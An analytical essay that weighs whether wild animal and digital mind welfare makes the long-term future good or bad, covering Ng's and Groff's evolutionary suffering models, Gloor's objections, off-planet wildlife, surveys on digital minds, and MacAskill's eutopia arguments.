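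Groff and Ng looked to psychology and economics for hints about how feeling actually rises with the resources spent on it. People notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as the difference between 100 and 110, so perception seems to follow the logarithm of the stimulus. Reported life satisfaction also rises with the logarithm of income. If feeling is likewise logarithmic, it equals ln(αC + 1), where C is the amount of resources used and α measures how readily resources turn into feeling. The balance between enjoyment and suffering then depends on α multiplied by M, the average resources available per animal. With 100 failures per success, suffering exceeds enjoyment once αM passes about 1.07, and if αM is below about 0.98, the arrangement that uses the fewest resources includes no suffering. With two failures per success, suffering exceeds enjoyment once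 αM passes about 1.67.

The curve is a guess, and even if we knew it, the answer would still be open. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Groff said that the comparisons with perception and income require "huge leaps".

The paper also claims some support from observation, since animals that die young in large numbers may not suffer much in their short lives. This support is weak, because a fish larva dies young when something eats it or it finds no food, whether or not natural selection has made its suffering milder.

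### What does a feeling cost?

The correction doesn't change Ng's other assumptions, and the one about costs is especially doubtful. Groff explained that the model counts the cost of suffering *n* times because an animal incurs a cost only for the feeling it actually has. That makes sense if the cost is the energy an animal burns while in pain. But Ng's examples include maintaining tissue, and an animal has to maintain its nerves whether or not it ever feels pain.

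If the only cost is the upkeep of the capacities for enjoyment and suffering, the cost per animal is C_E + C_S, whatever its chance of failing. This cost is lowest when S equals E, so total suffering is *n* times total enjoyment, where *n* is the number of failures per success. With 100 failures per success, the ratio is 100 to 1 for any curve with diminishing returns, and the Buddhist Premise is true after all. The real cost is probably a mixture of upkeep and use, in unknown proportions.

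The upkeep that pain requires could also mean that some animals suffer less. In *When feeling is worth it*, Alonso and Schuck-Paim argue that a short-lived animal, or one with few ways to respond to danger, may gain too little from feeling pain to justify maintaining the nervous system needed for it. Such an animal might avoid harm without feeling anything. But they concede that existing findings do not establish how much upkeep extreme pain requires.

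Agony may take no more energy than mild discomfort. A commenter on an article by Alonso and Schuck-Paim imagines two simple creatures, Dolores and Mildred. When they are starving, Dolores feels agony and Mildred feels mild discomfort, but both drop everything else to look for food. If agony takes no more energy, natural selection doesn't favor Mildred, and how bad starvation feels is partly a matter of chance. Alonso and Schuck-Paim accept this as a real possibility, though not the most likely one. If it is right, no model based on the energy that feelings require can show how much animals suffer.

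The model also treats reproduction as the only form of success. Mal Graham, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative who responded to Groff's talk, pointed out that most ants never reproduce, because only the queens do. It would be odd to conclude from this that every worker ant has a miserable life.

### The Evening Out Argument

Few people follow the mathematics, but many have picked up from it the simpler idea that suffering should become less severe when it becomes more probable, as Groff (2019) put it in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*. Browning and Veit use the same idea to suggest that young animals with little chance of survival may not be able to suffer much. If that were true, it would answer much of the pessimists' case.

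Lukas Gloor, who has written about the ethics of suffering, named this the Evening Out Argument and criticised it in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (February 2026). Gloor compares suffering to an alarm. An animal can bear a very loud alarm if it rarely sounds, but if it sounds nearly all the time and the animal can do little about the danger, the noise is mostly wasted.

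Gloor finds it plausible that pain is of little use to adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and spend the time mating, so an injured leg hardly matters to them. Most sea turtle hatchlings also die early, often killed by predators, but a turtle that survives can live another 50 to 80 years and needs its limbs throughout. Only survivors reproduce, so a capacity for pain that protects them for decades can spread through the population however many hatchlings die in pain. On Gloor's account, what matters is how useful pain would be to an animal that survived, not how likely the animal is to die young.

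This objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to every species. An animal could be born without the capacity for pain and develop it later, as may happen in fish that hatch as undeveloped larvae. Mayflies are also an imperfect example for the other side, because Gloor notes that they live much longer as nymphs, their immature stage, than as adults, and that nymphs have more reason to avoid injury.

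Gloor also argues that the alarm comparison fits injuries better than hunger or fear. An animal that gets burned learns to avoid fire, and it can remember the lesson after the pain ends. Hunger has to keep recurring, however common it is, because an animal that got used to it would stop foraging. Prey animals likewise have to stay vigilant for their vigilance to be useful. Gloor expects such states to be unpleasant more often than pleasant, because there are many ways for a body to be too cold, dehydrated or underfed, and only a few ways for it to have what it needs.

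He is right that hunger cannot fade away, but it doesn't follow that hunger must feel terrible, since Mildred's mild discomfort gets her to food as reliably as Dolores's agony. An animal needs its hunger to be stronger than its other urges at the right moments, and it could be even if all the animal's feelings were faint.

Some suffering has no use. A worm in the gut may cause pain for months, and nothing the host does will remove it. Many parasites do better if the host stays alive, so the pain can last. Old animals develop arthritis after they have finished breeding, when natural selection has little effect. Gloor sees no equally common case of animals that are uselessly happy, because an animal in constant bliss would probably neglect to eat or mate, while one in constant pain can often still reproduce. Of his two examples, parasites matter more for the overall balance, because in species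 that have many offspring very few animals live long enough to get arthritis.

Evolution may not be able to produce the efficient arrangement that the model describes. Natural selection can only modify what an animal's ancestors already had. Gloor, borrowing an example from Graham, notes that people have bad backs because they walk upright on a spine inherited from animals that walked on four legs. The capacity for pain may be just as badly designed. Fear and physical pain may also depend on partly separate systems, in which case an animal with less fear could take more risks and get hurt more often. Even a perfect arrangement would suit only the conditions in which it evolved. St Jules argues that when those conditions change, as they constantly do, animals' welfare is more likely to fall than to rise.

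### How much weight the models deserve

When Groff published his summary, Tomasik told him he had never considered Ng's proof more than an extremely weak argument and put more trust in watching animals and reading about their lives. Groff agreed that this sort of reasoning "deserves relatively low epistemic weight" and worried that some readers had missed how speculative the paper was. A commenter on Gloor's post wrote that scientists who study wild animal welfare give such arguments little weight because they expect welfare to depend on the details of each species.

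Arguing the opposite is also suspiciously easy. Another commenter suggested that evolution favours suffering because punishment often motivates animals better than reward does. Gloor replied, crediting St Jules, that animals learn to avoid what hurt them and return to what they enjoyed, so their pleasures should become more frequent than their pains. Both arguments sound reasonable, but neither includes measurements.

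Groff and Ng showed that a high death rate and diminishing returns do not together imply that suffering exceeds enjoyment. The 1995 proof that they do is mistaken, though Browning and Veit report that some writers still cite it. The correction does not show that enjoyment exceeds suffering, and as Groff said in his talk, it does not directly challenge the intuitive argument from early deaths. The plausibility of MacAskill's premise that wild lives are on average worse than nothing therefore depends only on the direct evidence.

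Biologists might be able to test one of the model's predictions. If 99 out of 100 young die in one species and 50 out of 100 in another, each animal that dies should suffer less in the first species, relative to what the survivors enjoy. Gloor's account predicts no such difference if the survivors of both species live equally long and have the same need to protect their bodies. Researchers could look for pairs of related species that fit this description and compare how carefully the young guard an injury and how much a painkiller changes their behaviour.

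## The value of a future with wild animals and digital minds

Whether a future is good on balance depends on three facts about each kind of being in it: how many there are, how much the welfare of each one counts, and how well their lives go on average. Call these *N*, *w* and *u*. The total value is then

V = *N*₁*w*₁*u*₁ + *N*₂*w*₂*u*₂ + …

with one term for each kind. On MacAskill's neuron weighting, wild fish are numerous enough today to make V negative even if their lives are only slightly bad. In the future, wild animals on other planets could do the same, and so could digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience.

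### Animals beyond Earth

The largest estimates of how many people could ever live depend on humanity settling other planets. Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals*, doubt that settlers would leave animals behind. Settlers might farm them for protein. They might also terraform a planet, altering it until it can support life from Earth, and a few animals would soon become many if the ecosystem flourished.

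Microbes could also spread to other planets. Horta and Rozas (2024) point out in *Animals and Longtermism* that nobody can completely sterilise a spacecraft, and that some scientists have discussed deliberately seeding other planets with living material, which they call directed panspermia. If the microbes eventually evolved into sentient animals, Horta and Rozas expect that scarcity and natural selection would produce species that have many offspring there too. Animals have already reached the Moon, when an Israeli lander carrying tardigrades (tiny, very hardy invertebrates) crashed there in 2019, but they had nothing to live on.

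The philosopher Gary O'Brien (2024), who wants longtermists to make animals a central concern, supposes that ten trillion wild animals die each year and that each has had only one minute more suffering than happiness. That is about 19 million years of suffering annually (his own figure is 18.2 million). If wildlife lasted a billion years on one more planet, an action that lowered the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent about 19 trillion years of suffering in expectation. O'Brien estimates that animals used for food suffer for 16 billion years annually, so he concludes that such an action would do as much good as ending all that suffering for over a thousand years.

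The result is huge because a billion years is so long, and it is negative only because the calculation assumes that each animal has a minute more suffering than happiness. With a minute more happiness instead, the same calculation would favor spreading wildlife. O'Brien acknowledges assuming, without argument, that most wild lives are bad. Seeding a planet with microbes may also be less dangerous than the calculation suggests. By O'Brien's own dates, life on Earth began about four billion years ago and sentient animals appeared only about half a billion years ago, so many planets might become uninhabitable before anything on them could suffer.

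Spreading life to more planets would change the balance only if the ratio of wildlife to people there differed from Earth's. Panspermia is the extreme case, because it would produce wildlife and no people. If settlers instead copied Earth a thousand times, with as many fish per person as now, the total would be a thousand times larger but would have the same sign. By the neuron count, the break-even welfare for fish would still be about −0.06.

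Some longtermists answer that humanity's survival matters mainly because people are the only known beings who can ask what would be good and act on the answer. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a similar view, on which the alternative to human survival is to leave the future to indifferent nature or to some successor species. O'Brien partly agrees. If people died out, animals would spread into the abandoned land, and nobody would be left to help them. For someone who thinks wild lives are bad, this is a reason to want humanity to survive. But people may not want to help, and the technology that could improve wild lives could also spread them. O'Brien worries that settlers who leave Earth with today's attitudes to animals may keep those attitudes even if people on Earth change theirs.

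Another reply is that people able to remake planets would have better uses for them than wildlife. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) contrasts views on which most of the cosmos should stay an untouched nature preserve with views on which a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces. Neither kind of view gives anyone a reason to fill a planet with wild animals such as fish. This is a good reply where people choose what to create, but it doesn't address accidental contamination or settlers who value wilderness for its own sake.

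### Digital minds

If people create digital minds in large numbers, MacAskill expects them to greatly outnumber biological beings. Two premises of the argument about wild animals would then apply to digital minds. First, there could be enormous numbers of them, since software is easy to copy. Second, the process that creates them need not promote their welfare. Natural selection spreads genes whether or not the animals carrying them are happy, and a company can similarly sell useful software even if running it causes suffering.

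Two other premises do not carry over to digital minds. A digital mind need not die young from hunger or predators, because its owner can stop running it. Its feelings would also come from training or design rather than natural selection, so cod mortality and Ng's model are not much of a guide to them. Simulated nature would be an exception. O'Brien reports Tomasik's speculation that people might one day build digital worlds full of sentient animals. If the simulation were faithful, early death would be part of it too.

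Digital lives could still be very short. Mogensen discusses a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which copies of human minds do most of the world's work, many of them existing for only the minutes or hours it takes to complete one task. If such lives are pleasant, this future looks excellent when we add up welfare, but it could be a catastrophe on a critical-level view. Suppose a good day is worth 1 and the threshold for a whole life is 1,000. A copy that enjoys two hours of work has a welfare of about 0.08, so creating it makes the world worse by almost 1,000. MacAskill favours acting on something close to a critical-level view, so he can't treat pleasant experience in short-lived digital minds as enough to make the future good.

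Farmed animals may be a better comparison to digital minds than wild animals are, because people create them in bulk for what they produce. Mogensen mentions the worry that people who treat animals so badly will treat digital minds as tools too. However, a programmer might be able to make a mind that enjoys its work, whereas a farmer can't easily breed a hen that enjoys a cage.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to rate the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years after its creation. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. Among the 52 people who answered,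 the median rating was 5.0 and the mean was 4.4, and 20 percent expected a negative balance.

The optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that training might link success at a task with pleasant experience, that happy minds might work or sell better, and that digital minds might be able to change themselves to avoid suffering. The pessimists expected developers to care about usefulness rather than happiness, and users to mistreat minds whose feelings they don't recognise. They also thought training itself might cause suffering, and some mentioned a lack of legal protection and the boredom of repetitive work.

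These answers give only weak support to optimism. The average is barely above neutral, and a rating on a seven-point scale can't be added to the sum as an amount of welfare. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, though it isn't clear in which direction this would bias the answers about welfare. They also told participants to consider only minds with at least roughly a typical person's capacity for welfare, so the answers don't cover simpler digital minds, which would be the nearest equivalent of small fish.

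Even the number of digital minds is very hard to predict. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, sets consciousness aside and counts AI systems that have enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. He bases one estimate on how people might use such systems and another on the likely supply of AI chips. He finds that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

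Digital minds are hard to count partly because it is unclear what counts as one mind. A single model on a single cluster of chips might act as a virtual friend to a hundred people. Shiller would count a hundred minds, because he counts from the users' side, but there might be only one subject of experience, or none. In his median case, most digital minds are companions, assistants and game characters, but the expected number depends more on unlikely cases with vast numbers of simulated people or automated office workers.

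If Shiller's estimates are about right, digital minds will probably not outweigh wild animals by 2050. Weighted by neuron count, wild fish are equivalent to about 136 billion people (17 times 8 billion), and ten billion digital minds, each weighted the same as a person, would total less than a tenth of that. Digital minds with far more capacity for welfare than a person could change this. Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital welfare would belong, after ten years, to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity, and the median answer was 7.5 percent.

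### Eutopia and anti-eutopia

MacAskill bases his optimism in *What We Owe the Future* on a comparison between eutopia, the best possible future, and anti-eutopia, the worst, rather than on population counts. People often pursue what is good for themselves or others because it is good, but they rarely cause harm for its own sake. Factory farming is terrible for chickens, for example, but its customers want cheap meat and wouldn't pay extra for the suffering. MacAskill infers that people are much more likely to use their growing wealth and power to make the future as good as possible than as bad as possible.

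He also thinks the worst future would be much worse than the best one would be good, so the difference in likelihood has to make up for the difference in value. Let eutopia be worth +1 with probability *p*, and anti-eutopia −*k* with probability *q*. Together they contribute

*p* − *kq*

which is positive only if *p*/*q* is greater than *k*. If the worst future is ten times as bad as the best is good, eutopia must be more than ten times as likely. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about ethics, suffering should get roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. That would put *k* between 4 and 10 if anti-eutopia contained as much suffering as eutopia contains happiness. The argument from people's motives makes a ratio of 10 to 1 believable, but it doesn't provide a number.

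People can also cause suffering deliberately without being sadists. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, imagines that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she causes the suffering precisely because Bob finds it so bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that little research on such threats is public and that they have not looked into them closely. Until someone does, the claim that people rarely aim at bad outcomes is less secure than it first appears.

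Another objection is that most possible futures are neither eutopia nor anti-eutopia. Nobody designed wild nature, so an argument about what people aim at has no bearing on whether it is good or bad. The same goes for by-products of human plans, such as factory farms or badly made digital minds. If all the middling futures have an average value of *m*, the expected value of the future is

*p* − *kq* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*m*

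The table shows how bad the middle must be to cancel out the extremes when *k* is 10. The probabilities are invented.

| Chance of eutopia | Chance of anti-eutopia | Contribution of the two extremes | Break-even value of the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| 5% | 0.1% | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| 1% | 0.05% | +0.005 | −0.005 |

In the bottom row, eutopia is twenty times as likely as anti-eutopia, twice the ratio the condition requires. The expected value is still negative if the average middling future is more than half a percent as bad as eutopia is good.

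MacAskill could reply that half a percent of eutopia's value is a great deal. If the best futures are astronomically better than anything unplanned, then wild nature is close to zero on this scale, whatever its sign, and a small chance of eutopia is enough to outweigh it. He argues in *Better Futures* that even a future most people would call a utopia might achieve only a small part of what is possible. But according to the same essays, the best futures are a narrow target, which makes *p* smaller too. The conclusion then depends on how the chance of eutopia compares with the average badness of the middle. Both numbers are small, and nobody has a good estimate of either. In the 2022 book, MacAskill says only that focusing on the two extremes lets us "make some progress", which is a fair assessment of the argument.

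### Can happiness outweigh extreme suffering?

Some critics reject the whole calculation because they think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, so for them no finite *k* is large enough. Given the choice, they would prevent one lifetime of unrelieved torture rather than create any number of blissful lives.

MacAskill defends the value of creating happy lives by appealing to symmetry. He told 80,000 Hours that if it is bad to create a life of extreme suffering, it should be good to create a wonderful one, and he asked listeners to imagine a life in which every day is as good as their best. This argument may persuade someone who sees no value in creating happy people, but it doesn't establish how much suffering their happiness can outweigh. A critic could accept that creating happy lives is good and still choose to prevent torture instead.

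The critics' view also follows from premises that many people accept. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, begins with two:

1. Some number of lives of extreme agony would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives one adds to the world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living alongside them makes the world worse overall.

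He also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice don't change which option is better.

Given these assumptions, premise 1 implies that even a single life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If one such life were no worse than, say, a thousand slightly bad lives, then two would be no worse than two thousand, and any number of lives of agony would be no worse than a thousand times as many slightly bad ones. That contradicts premise 1. By premise 2, for any population of happy people, however large, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh it. One life of agony is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so it also outweighs the happy population.

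Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion and considers how to avoid it. Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable helps little, because a slightly weaker version of the argument still works. Rejecting premise 1 leads most naturally to the view that a vast number of almost-worthwhile lives can be worse than ten billion lives of pure agony, which many people find repugnant. Rejecting premise 2 means accepting that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them.

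The last option would greatly change the argument about wild animals. Mogensen suggests that fish and other animals that die very young may be barely conscious, so if their lives are bad, they may be only slightly bad. If so, the best human lives could outweigh them however many there were, and multiplying numbers by weights and welfare would give the wrong answer. Optimists could use this argument, but they would have to accept that no number of slightly bad lives could ever outweigh the best human lives, and show that an animal that starves for a day or suffocates in a predator's stomach has had only a slightly bad life. The argument also wouldn't apply to anti-eutopia, where the lives would be far worse than that.

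### How good compared with what is possible?

According to Forethought, when MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it might be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent because of arguments about moral agreement and bargaining, and after closer analysis he settled on 5 to 10 percent. One of these arguments is that groups with different values can trade. If most people care little about digital minds but could easily treat them well, a minority who care a lot could offer the majority something in return for doing so.

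These percentages measure how much of the best achievable value the future will probably capture. On this scale, extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. An estimate of 5 to 10 percent implies that the future's expected value is positive, but the essays aren't meant to prove this. MacAskill writes that they are mostly about making good futures better rather than avoiding futures worse than nothing.

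A simple model from *Better Futures* treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. In this model, a future can be good and still fall far short of the best, but it can't be bad, since no factor is ever negative. If one factor, such as the welfare of digital minds, were instead equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1, half of all futures would have negative value, and the expected value would be zero.

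Whether preventing extinction does good also depends on whether the future's value is positive or negative. In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80 percent and a future in which we survive is worth 10 percent as much as the best one. Removing all risk of extinction would add 2 percent of the best future's value in expectation, and so would raising the future's value from 10 to 12.5 percent. If the future were worth −10 percent instead, removing the risk would lose 2 percent, but raising the future's value to −7.5 percent would still gain 2 percent.
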